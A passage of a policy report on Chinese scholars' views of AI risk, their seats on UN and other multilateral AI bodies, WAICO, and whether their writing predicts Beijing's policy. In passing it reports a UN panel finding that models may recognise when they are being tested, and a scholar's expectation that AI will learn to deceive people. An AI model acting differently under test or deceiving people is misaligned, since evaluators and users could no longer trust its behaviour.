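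Scholars who take loss of control seriously also worry about unequal development. At the Capitol, Xue used the word "frightening" to describe a world in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing. He did not use it to describe extinction. Poorer countries may see safety and equal development as competing concerns, because a safety requirement that a large laboratory can easily afford could keep a small one out of the market.

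Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law has questioned whether AI governance should be organised around risk. At the 2024 Shanghai forum she said that China was pursuing a values-based strategy that separates immediate risks from uncertain future effects and plans for both. She also called China a "leading follower" that needs rules which help the technology develop. Her approach allows for catastrophic risk but would make it harder to justify burdensome restrictions to address a danger that has not yet appeared.

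Talk of catastrophe could also serve American interests by justifying export controls or persuading governments to trust only a few large companies. Cai Cuihong's limits on what safety talks may restrict reflect a similar worry that AI security will become an "all-purpose justification". She does not dispute the danger itself, but objects to who defines it and what they do in its name.

American politicians have given her some grounds for concern. After the Capitol panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. In an editorial headline, *The Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation with China a dangerous fantasy. But a government can exploit a real danger, so evidence of self-interest in Washington is little help in judging whether Yao and Hinton are right.

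Zeng and Xue distrust AI companies for different reasons. Zeng told Sanders that companies want people to believe today's systems understand them, and he thinks this false trust could itself lead to catastrophe. Xue told *People's Daily* that the developers of large models should not decide society's direction. Both suspect that companies have too much influence, and both want limits on superintelligence.

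In a Chinese-language report, researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre make the opposite complaint, that the United States and some other Western countries have turned from preventing loss of control over AI towards competition and development. They cite the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's delay in passing an AI law. By 2026, American officials were warning that regulation could slow their companies down, so a Chinese scholar who had suspected Washington of exaggerating the danger in 2023 would have found that harder to argue.

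### How widely scholars share these views

Quotations from a few prominent people can't show what most Chinese scholars think, especially since the people quoted most often are atypical. Organisers of international safety meetings have good reason to invite Chinese experts who share their concerns, and MIRI, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, compiled its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Scholars who consider the idea of extinction absurd may also never write about it, leaving nothing to quote.

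The surveys cited in these discussions cover AI researchers and the general public, not Chinese specialists in law, public policy or international relations. Krueger told Sanders that in several surveys, most AI researchers who publish at the leading technical venues gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something equally bad. Xue has cited the 14th Survey on the Scientific Literacy of Chinese Citizens, which found broadly positive attitudes to AI among the general public, but he gave no sample size.

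A draft report from I-AIIG draws on experts' remarks at several open and closed academic meetings, including some at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The report expects no early agreement on what "safe and trustworthy" AI means. It distinguishes threats to human survival from more general risks, and dangers in the AI system itself from dangers in how people use it. It does not count how many experts held each view.

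An anonymous survey of scholars at the main institutes would be much more informative, especially if it had separate questions on how likely each danger is and how much funding should go to it. A scholar could agree with Yao that AI will learn to deceive people and still want to spend the next research grant on unemployment.

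## Chinese academics in UN and other multilateral bodies

Chinese academics also sit on international bodies that advise governments about AI. The United Nations has chosen most of the Chinese academics on its AI bodies from outside the policy institutes best known abroad.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Chinese members | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | The Secretary-General | Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan | Personal |
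| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026–2029 | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Wang Jian, Song Haitao | Personal |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition, 2025 | Governments name an advisory panel; the chair recruits writers and senior advisers | Zeng Yi (panel); Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin (advisers) | Zeng as China's nominee, the others as individuals |
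| UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration | The Secretary-General nominates, the Economic and Social Council appoints | Xue Lan | Personal |

### The advisory body of 2023–2024

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body in October 2023. Its 39 members included Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped write an unofficial draft of a Chinese AI law.

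In September 2024, the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. Member states endorsed both that month in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established them in August 2025, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

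This is a good record for an advisory report, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it was Zeng's or Zhang's work, because all the members signed a single text. The two also did not share a Chinese position that they could have written into it. Zhang doubts that governance should be organised around risk, while Zeng has called for a stop to superintelligence. Membership may have helped them more by raising their standing abroad. Zeng, for example, spoke at the UN in the month the report came out.

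### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual assessment of what researchers know about the technology's benefits and risks. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. Secretary-General Guterres made his choice after two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

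In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of appointees to the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel, as did China and Russia, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

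Neither Chinese member comes from a university institute for AI governance. Wang Jian is an engineer who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, Alibaba Cloud, and now directs ZJ Lab, a research laboratory in Hangzhou. Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Lab that belongs to CnAISDA. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) also links Song to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Both men have expertise suited to a scientific panel, and Song's work includes policy, but the scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan are left to comment on the panel's work from outside.

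The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it, partly because models may have memorised test questions or may recognise when they are being tested. It also found that a few companies and countries control most of the computing power. The United States has about 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Military AI lies outside the panel's mandate. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

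Fudan's AI governance centre, CGAIG, credits Wang and Song with helping the panel reflect the perspective of the Global South, and notes that the report covers Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This is weak evidence of the two academics' influence, because any competent survey of open models in 2026 would include Qwen and DeepSeek, and the panel has members from many developing countries.

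In its list of gaps in the report, the centre asks for independent testing, a shared way to report incidents and stronger safeguards for open models. The last request is unusual because Chinese writers mostly present open models as a benefit to developing countries. The centre also praises open models for this, but accepts that anyone who can download a model can misuse it.

### The International AI Safety Report

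Governments have a more direct role in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Each participating country names a member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. China's nominee for the first full edition, in January 2025, was Zeng, who could object to a passage but not remove it. The senior advisers, whom governments did not choose, included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua.

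The report may have influenced China more than these three influenced the report. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. Xue Lan used a similar division in *People's Daily* that month, with loss of control in place of malfunction. Chinese officials could have found such broad categories elsewhere, but a document that Chinese scientists helped to review is easier to cite in Beijing than one produced only by foreigners.

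### Personal capacity and state nominees

Members who serve in a personal capacity are not supposed to receive instructions from their governments, and what they agree to does not commit those governments. When a member is a state's nominee, others usually take the member's comments as a guide to what the government thinks. Zeng has served in both roles, within about a year of each other and on much the same subject.

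The distinction between government representatives and independent experts is blurred even formally, because a government can nominate an expert who then serves in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes Wang and Song as China's "two nominations", and uses the same words for the German and American members. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it objected to an expert who helped manage a large state-owned bank and who, it said, had been nominated by Russia.

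The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that panel members are to be independent of any government, company or institution. But nearly all of them have employers, and Chinese universities and public laboratories answer to party committees that can discipline their staff. A member who works at one already knows which opinions would cause trouble at home, so nobody has to send instructions.

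Song's public appearances show how easily the roles mix. In July 2026 he presented the panel's preliminary findings at the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). On 31 July he spoke at a briefing at UN headquarters, where China's mission to the UN promoted that conference to representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations. IT之家's *我国在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会吹风会* (2026) ("China holds a UN briefing on the 2026 World AI Conference") identifies him as a member of the panel. The diplomats therefore heard an independent expert as part of a Chinese government presentation, although there is nothing improper about a scientist describing a conference to diplomats or explaining a UN report at home.

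Two Americans sit on the panel although their government voted against it. The head of a Chinese public laboratory would be very unlikely to join a UN body that Beijing had opposed. Beijing supports this panel, so Wang and Song have not faced that choice, and their independence remains largely untested.

Britain suggested a partial remedy at the February meeting, urging the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. If the panel also recorded dissenting views, readers could see whether any country's members regularly sided with their government. Doubts about the panel's independence extend beyond its Chinese members. In July, five researchers argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish that independence.

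### Xue Lan's UN posts

Xue's longest-standing field is public administration, and he sits on the UN's Committee of Experts on Public Administration, which advises the Economic and Social Council on how governments can work better. The Internet Governance Forum's biography, *Mr. Lan Xue*, also lists him as a member of the forum's Leadership Panel and of the board of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network. The forum is an annual UN meeting on internet policy, and the network is a group of universities and research centres that works under UN auspices. The biography is undated, so some of these posts may have ended.

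None of Xue's UN roles gives him authority over AI, but they make him familiar to UN officials, which probably helps I-AIIG attract them to its forums. No UN decision on AI can be traced to his service.

He has also advised the UN directly as head of I-AIIG. At a consultation in March 2026 on the coming policy dialogue, he argued that controlling risks and promoting development are "mutually reinforcing", and that countries should make their different rules compatible. Tsinghua University's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) gives his remarks. Xue's influence on the agenda is very hard to isolate, because the consultations lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and because most participants could accept his points.

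### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society groups. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and human oversight. The scientific panel presented its report to the delegates.

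In the consultations, governments had been the only group to rank capacity building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. China had asked the scientific panel in February to treat capacity building as a "core issue", which put it closer to most governments than to the scientists and campaigners.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

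I-AIIG held a side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on AI policy in multilateral institutions. The event was not a formal part of the Dialogue, but such events let a university institute talk to delegates who may never visit Beijing. At the AI for Good summit that followed in Geneva, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models.

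### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO a year earlier. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. It is therefore outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

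WAICO's founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, but no Western country. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. Three days later the foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and was still in preparation, Xinhua reported.

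WAICO's first priority is capacity building, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and to support the UN's role in governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's aims.

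The agreement covers WAICO's structure, membership and decision procedures. But Xinhua said membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, so WAICO is designed more to spread AI than to restrain it. It could train a regulator in Laos or Tanzania to test a model, but a member that released a dangerous model would apparently face no penalty.

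Chinese scholars generally present WAICO as an addition to the UN. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, writing when WAICO was still a proposal, lists it among China's contributions in *China's Role in Global AI Governance* (2025) and describes the UN as a hub that should bring together the results of many initiatives. On this view, the UN provides legitimacy and a place for general agreement, while a smaller organisation carries out practical projects.

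Lu Chuanying of Tongji describes WAICO in more competitive terms. In a short comment after the signing, Lu said that WAICO would build on China's path of open, lightweight models, and that this path differs in essence from a Western one of closed systems, technical control and monopoly. Lu expects China's path to suit developing countries, and does not mention the UN. Lu overstates the contrast, since some Western companies release open models and some Chinese companies have begun to hold back or delay theirs. The comment also makes WAICO sound like one side in a contest, which is how its critics see it.

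Fudan's scholars have a practical stake in the project, because CGAIG trains people from the countries that WAICO aims to serve. At the university's forum in July, vice president Chen Zhimin said that its new reports showed the "perspective and stands of China and the Global South" (quoted in CGTN's *World AI Conference*). One of the reports is an index that evaluates AI governance from the Global South's point of view. Chen's wording implies that China and developing countries agree, but an independent index should test whether they do.

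### The argument over the UN

The Chinese case for governing AI through the UN starts with membership. The UN counts 118 countries that have taken no part in any of the influential international processes on AI governance. Their citizens still use AI systems and may lose jobs or money because of them. The UN is the only forum where all these countries have a seat. Jiang adds that poorer countries may lose their voice if they depend on foreign technology. The argument is strong for questions such as whether models work in local languages or whether a hospital can check the system it has bought.

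The case for the UN is weaker for frontier AI. If the United States and China have about 90 percent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, an agreement between them would do more to prevent loss of control than a declaration by the other 191 UN members. A sensible reply is that preventing loss of control needs a different forum from the work better suited to the UN. Beijing and Washington could still agree on safety tests between themselves, and a scientific panel with written contributions from both countries' experts could give them a common starting point.

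Critics also say that the UN is too slow. The advisory body began work in October 2023, and the panel it recommended published its first findings 33 months later. The panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would have doubled about five to eight times over those 33 months. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report took about six months to produce, with far fewer governments involved.

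Much of the UN's delay, however, came from setting up the panel. Its 40 members took office in February 2026 and published their report in July, which is quick for a group that had not worked together before. Later editions should avoid the setup delay, but governments will still have to make policy, which is slower.

A more serious objection is that the UN's rules centre on state sovereignty. Governments there can discuss how a company trains a model, but none has to admit an inspector or change its laws. People whose government uses AI to watch or censor them get little help from a forum in which that government speaks for them. The American delegate raised almost the opposite worry before the February vote. She objected to the panel, "with sovereignty in mind", as an overreach of the UN's mandate. American diplomats have also warned about international bodies under the influence of authoritarian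 governments.

Defenders can answer that sovereignty protects weak states as well as repressive ones. A small country has good reason to want a say over the foreign systems that run its schools or payments. China and the United States would also probably reject a stronger inspectorate. This explains why the UN's rules are weak, but people endangered by their own government remain unprotected.

WAICO, a new organisation in Shanghai, makes the Chinese position harder to defend because it adds to problems that Xue and Jiang have identified. Xue has complained that overlapping institutions already leave countries in a maze of rules, and Jiang lists fragmentation among the main problems. Tanner and colleagues describe WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. When a journalist asked how WAICO relates to the UN's work on AI, spokesperson Lin Jian replied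 that China supports governance under the UN framework (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Lin did not say which body should take precedence if their work conflicts.

UN officials have been friendlier to WAICO than its critics have. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. His technology envoy said he hoped it would work closely with the UN. Both had diplomatic reasons to be polite to the host. WAICO's members do not seem to be choosing a bloc. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the agreement a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and other AI materials.

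Other critics think WAICO may not matter. Participants in the July discussion called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it lacked Western and African members. They seem to be wrong about Africa, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African countries among the founders. Their complaint about commitments is fairer. At the Shanghai conference, China promised developing countries 5,000 training places, but that is only about 1,000 a year for all of them together.

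Funding is another way to compare China's support for the two institutions. The donors that the scientific panel thanks in its report include Germany, Japan, Spain and an American foundation, but not China. CGAIG observes that rich countries still pay for much of the work meant to benefit the Global South, and asks them to share control as well as funds. A Chinese contribution to the panel would be good evidence that Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel, as its diplomats say, and would cost far less than running a headquarters in Shanghai.

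The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could most easily conflict over technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already develops standards for testing AI. If WAICO helps its members apply them, poor countries would gain expertise without facing another set of rules. If WAICO bases its own standards on Chinese products, a ministry that buys a Chinese system may later find it expensive to switch to another supplier.

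## Whether scholarship predicts official positions

Foreign analysts often read Chinese professors' articles for clues to what Beijing will do next. An article may be advice that the author hopes officials will take. It may also be a trial balloon, an idea that officials let someone else publish so that they can watch the reaction and disown it if necessary. Other articles may explain a policy that leaders have already settled or give the professor's own opinion.

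These readings roughly match four descriptions of Chinese scholars that *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry 2025) draws from earlier research. The last column of the table is inferred from those descriptions.

| Reading | Closest term in the research | What it suggests about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Epistemic community (experts whose shared knowledge officials use) | The decision is still open |
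| Trial balloon | Signalling | Some officials are considering the idea |
| Explanation of settled policy | Mirroring | The decision has already been made |
| Personal view | Free marketplace of ideas | Very little, unless many independent experts agree |

### Telling the four apart

On 3 July 2026 Legal Daily, a state newspaper for the legal profession, published an interview about whether China should have a comprehensive AI law. The interviewees were Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school. Zhi said China should first make rules for particular sectors and pass a single law when conditions were ripe.

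The newspaper introduced Zhi as an expert who receives a special State Council allowance. Mokry counts these allowances as a sign of closeness to the party-state, along with seats on advisory committees, earlier government service and state research grants. An expert with such ties is less likely to be giving a purely private opinion, but the ties do little to show which of the other readings is right, because the people who advise officials also explain their policies.

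The outlet is a slightly better guide to official positions, because editors at a state newspaper are unlikely to print an argument they think the leadership would reject. Scholars have more freedom to express personal views in academic journals or on foreign websites.

Timing is usually the most useful evidence. The State Council and the national legislature published their annual legislative plans on 11 May, more than seven weeks before the interview, and Zhi began by quoting them, so most of the interview is best read as explaining settled policy. An article that makes the same argument before it appears in a plan or a leader's speech is more informative, although its author may have seen a draft of the official text.

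Even so, part of the interview was probably advice. Zhi introduced his priorities for the next three to five years with "I personally think". According to the fuller text of the interview, one of them was to move the rules on algorithm registration and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-level law. Deciding which reading fits each claim is safer than choosing one for a whole article.

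The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), appeared two days later and loses this distinction. The editors merged the two scholars' answers without saying who had said what and left out "I personally think", so a foreign reader could easily take Zhi's priorities for an agreed position. The headline also changed, from a call to give innovation and development a prominent place to a call for effective legislation. The English text still includes the recommendation that China remove barriers to AI development, so the changes look more like ordinary shortening than an attempt to mislead.

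Differences between the Chinese and English versions of a document matter more when they change a commitment. For example, CnAISDA's first proposals mentioned warning thresholds only in the English version. In such cases, the Chinese text is normally the better guide to what officials in China have accepted.

If a publication is later deleted, as Peking University's 2022 report on decoupling was, its author probably wasn't explaining settled policy. The deletion doesn't show whether the author was expressing a personal view or floating a trial balloon that failed, or that the author was wrong. An article still being online is much weaker evidence, since most academic articles are too obscure for anyone to bother removing.

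### Research on when experts matter

Mokry argues that experts' influence on Chinese foreign policy depends on how close they are to the party-state and how clearly the state signals that it wants their expertise. The state can signal this generally, for example by giving think tanks more money and status, or on a specific topic, mainly by calling for research proposals. She traces ideas from experts' writing into official rhetoric.

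Conditions for scholars and think tanks have moved in different directions. Between 2013 and 2016, scholars had generous funding and a relatively open academic environment. Xi then gave a speech on ideological work in universities, political control tightened, and the share of international relations topics in the National Social Science Fund's calls declined. Think tanks received larger budgets and more encouragement from 2015. An institute such as CISS is both a think tank and part of a university, so it is hard to say which trend should affect it more.

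Mokry cites analysts at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and an institute in Guangdong as an example of strong demand making up for weak connections. Both think tanks answered to local authorities and had limited ties to Beijing. She finds that their analysts still influenced China's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance by identifying problems in the existing system and describing how to change it.

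Her other example is the reverse case, where the state showed little interest in scholars' advice but well-connected scholars still had influence. Wang Yiwei argued in 2016 that China should learn from the United States and offer widely applicable solutions to international problems. From 2021, China launched its Global Development Initiative and Global Security Initiative, which broadly fit that description.

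The second example is less convincing. Five years passed between Wang's argument and the first of these initiatives, and Mokry writes that the government had begun to look beyond its Belt and Road infrastructure programme after 2015, with scholars broadening their focus "similarly". Wang may have been following the government as much as leading it. Both examples also end in success, so a stronger test would include well-connected experts whom officials ignored and experts distant from officials who wrote unprompted. Official rhetoric is also much easier to change than a law or a budget.

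Her advice to watch funding, leaders' speeches and the treatment of scholars is still useful. In her view, these often change months before official documents do.

In their study of 69,154 articles, Xie and colleagues combined data from GDELT, a database that monitors news worldwide, with measures of entropy, which describes how evenly something is spread over categories. If a think tank's articles are divided equally among four subjects, their entropy is 2 bits. If 85 percent are on one subject and 5 percent on each of the others, it is about 0.85 bits.

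Xie and colleagues compared official think tanks, university think tanks and "social" think tanks, which are outside both government and universities. The social think tanks contracted sharply during what they call the 2022 crisis, then partly recovered. Official think tanks were much more stable because they had steady support from the state. Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to how much an institution depends on others for resources and how politically sensitive its work is.

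The result is a reason not to infer too much when a think tank stops publishing on a subject, since it may have lost money or become more cautious while officials remain as interested as before. The study doesn't match articles with later policies, so it can't show whether the articles predicted them. News data also partly reflect what journalists chose to cover. Entropy measures variety rather than independence, so ten articles praising ten different government policies would have high entropy.

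### How far an article should move an estimate

A forecaster needs to know how much more often a certain kind of article appears when a policy is coming than when it is not. Nobody seems to have measured this for Chinese AI policy, but invented numbers can show how the reasoning works.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China will adopt some policy within a year. Out of 100 such cases, China would adopt the policy in 20. If supportive articles appear beforehand in 60 percent of those 20 cases and in 30 percent of the other 80, they appear in 12 cases that end in the policy and 24 that don't. A reader who sees such an article should therefore raise the estimate from 20 percent to 12 out of 36, or 33 percent.

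If the articles appear in only 15 percent of the second group, they are four times as likely when the policy is coming. There are then 12 cases of each kind, and the estimate rises to 50 percent. The general rule is:

odds after the article = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 2 in the first version and 4 in the second. The starting odds are 1 to 4, so the final odds are 1 to 2 in the first version and 1 to 1 in the second.

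Several articles can move the estimate much further, but only if their authors decided independently to write them. The table uses a ratio of 2 for the first article. In the middle column, each later author has a 50 percent chance of copying the first and otherwise decides independently.

| Supportive articles | All independent | Half of later authors copy | All later authors copy |
|---|---|---|---|
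| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 5 | 89% | 53% | 33% |

Five independent articles would make the policy very likely, but one article and four copies are no stronger evidence than the one article alone. The scholars who write about AI and security know one another well, so their articles are probably closer to copies than to independent evidence.

Articles prompted by the same event, much like articles that copy one another, are weaker evidence than independent ones. AI Safety in China recorded that Sun Chenghao, Xiao Qian, Cai Cuihong and CICIR all published views on cooperation with the United States over AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and the days before it. Sun and Xiao work at the same centre. Editors would have wanted articles on cooperation that week whether or not the presidents planned to agree on AI talks, so the four publications were much weaker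 evidence of an agreement than four unprompted ones would have been.

If officials arranged all five articles in the example, the campaign might be strong evidence. A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the estimate from 20 to 71 percent. But the five articles would still count as one piece of evidence, and the reader would first need a good reason to think that officials had arranged them. Articles that merely repeat a leader's speech add almost nothing for someone who has already read the speech.

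### The scholars' draft AI laws

China's proposed AI law is the clearest case of scholarship pointing to a law that did not arrive on time. The State Council put an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, and that August a CASS team led by Zhou Hui published a complete draft. The safety organisation Concordia AI arranged for the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

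The draft's main tool was a "negative list" of AI activities. Companies would need a government permit to develop or provide anything on the list, but would only have to register for everything else. A new National AI Office would coordinate regulation. Developers of foundation models, which other companies adapt to many uses, would have an independent oversight body, made up mainly of outsiders, that reported every year. The draft also required human control of autonomous AI systems.

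Several specialists discussed the draft in a DigiChina forum. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both pointed out that the effect of the negative list would depend on its contents, which the draft did not specify. Shi also doubted that a new office without strong powers could end rivalry between regulators, because privacy enforcement was still divided among several agencies even though a law had named a coordinator. Qiheng Chen noted that the draft did not separately address open-source models, whose developers may be researchers with little money for compliance.

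A second group published its own draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024. It devoted a chapter to promoting AI, with public computing power for smaller companies and support for open-source software. The draft would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they named the source, used the work for a different purpose and did not unreasonably harm its owner. People whose rights an AI decision might significantly affect would be able to demand an explanation and a new decision involving a human.

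There were good reasons at the time to expect a law fairly soon. The seven drafters came from six universities and CAICT. Global Times reported that all of them had worked on legislation before, and that scholars usually produce two or three drafts before an important law passes. According to MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024), the government prompted the experts to write the proposal. In May 2024 the State Council again listed the law for submission to the legislature (Geopolitechs, 2024).

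No law followed, and according to the *China x AI Reference list*, the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include one. Singer and Sheehan describe the delay as part of a wider effort to help Chinese companies catch up after ChatGPT, during which regulators made smaller changes to existing rules. Zhang Linghan, who had led the second draft, summed up the mood in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

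The scholars kept working on draft laws anyway. The CASS team added intellectual property rules in version 2.0 and planned English, French and Spanish translations, according to Global Times. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* kept the negative list. In October 2026 four institutes, including Zhejiang University's law school, published another draft. Caixin reported that it dealt with users' rights as well as companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many approvals.

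Official interest also revived in 2026. In May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but the legislature said only that the relevant bodies should research and draft it, with a review "as circumstances allow". In July a spokesman for the economic planning agency, the NDRC, promised to speed up work on the law, according to IT之家. Caixin reported that another NDRC official made a similar promise on 3 November, when China still had no unified AI law.

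The legislature's wording would have been a better guide to which laws would pass than the scholars' drafts. In March 2026, CGTN reported, its leaders said they would make a law against cross-border corruption, advance one on Antarctic activities and "strengthen research" on AI legislation. The legislature passed the first two on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), while the AI law was still in preparation.

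The drafts were weak evidence of when the law would come. Once the State Council announced its plan, scholars had an obvious reason to write them, and probably would have whether the law was one year away or ten. In the terms of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio was close to 1 for anyone who had already read the plan.

A government office asked scholars to work on a personal information law, and the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua and his team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and by the time the law took effect in 2021, technology had changed so much that little of their text survived in it. China may likewise pass an AI law that differs in most respects from the scholars' drafts.

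The AI law is also a difficult case for Mokry's theory. The state had signalled demand for two years in a row, and at least some drafters were close to officials, yet three years of work did not produce a law. She could plausibly reply that demand fell when leaders put growth first. But the clearest public sign of that was the law's absence from the 2025 plan, which came too late to help anyone who had predicted a law in 2024.

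### Scoring three cases

The drafts look worse beside two other cases in which Chinese experts argued for something before the government acted.

| Case | What experts wanted | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Limits on AI in nuclear command; in 2022 some wanted a ban | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use the weapons | Right about the direction, too ambitious about the scope |
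| AI safety body | A counterpart to foreign safety institutes, discussed publicly in June 2024 | Supported CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 | Right about the timing, only partly right about the form |
| National AI law | Complete drafts in August 2023 and March 2024 | Had passed no law by November 2026 | Wrong about the timing; the content is still untested |

Scholarship correctly predicted the nuclear statement, but this is unimpressive because almost every specialist already supported human control. AI Safety in China attributes the statement to the official talks in Geneva six months earlier rather than to academic work.

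The safety body is a better example of expert proposals predicting official action. The experts' demand was more specific, and the body launched only eight months after the public discussion. But an outside deadline also helped. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts had told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation to the November 2024 meeting of safety institutes.

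The AI law had no such deadline and would have required much harder decisions from the government. A law would have to settle which ministry regulates what and how much companies must do, whereas a joint statement does not bind companies and CnAISDA left its members' powers unchanged. Scholars' proposals may therefore predict easy steps better than difficult ones. Three cases are far too few to establish this, especially since they are well known partly because foreigners were already interested in them.

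### The scholars whom foreigners read

People who cannot read Chinese see an unrepresentative sample of Chinese scholarship. Translators have limited time, so they choose texts that their readers care about. Scholars who want a foreign audience write in English or arrange their own translations, as the CASS team did.

Selective translation can badly distort the picture. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Chinese articles on AI policy discuss catastrophic risk. If translators choose 20 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900, half of the articles in English will discuss catastrophic risk, although the true share is 10 percent. Reading more translations would not correct the error if translators kept choosing in the same way.

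The sample may also over-represent people with less power. Sheehan finds that the Chinese experts and officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power, and that powerful ones often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners. China's internet regulator, for instance, is powerful but deals mainly with domestic matters. Sheehan expects the AI safety group of TC260, a standards committee under that regulator, to become important in how the party-state handles frontier AI risks. The group's technical drafts may well be a better guide to future testing rules than a professor's article in *China Daily*.

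Hindsight adds another bias. After a government adopts a policy, analysts look for the scholar who proposed it first, and they rarely look for the many proposals that were never adopted. For a fair test, researchers would need to start with a fixed list of Chinese journals, record every policy recommended in them over a year, and check two or three years later which the government had adopted. They would also have to record the policies the government adopted that no scholar had proposed in print.
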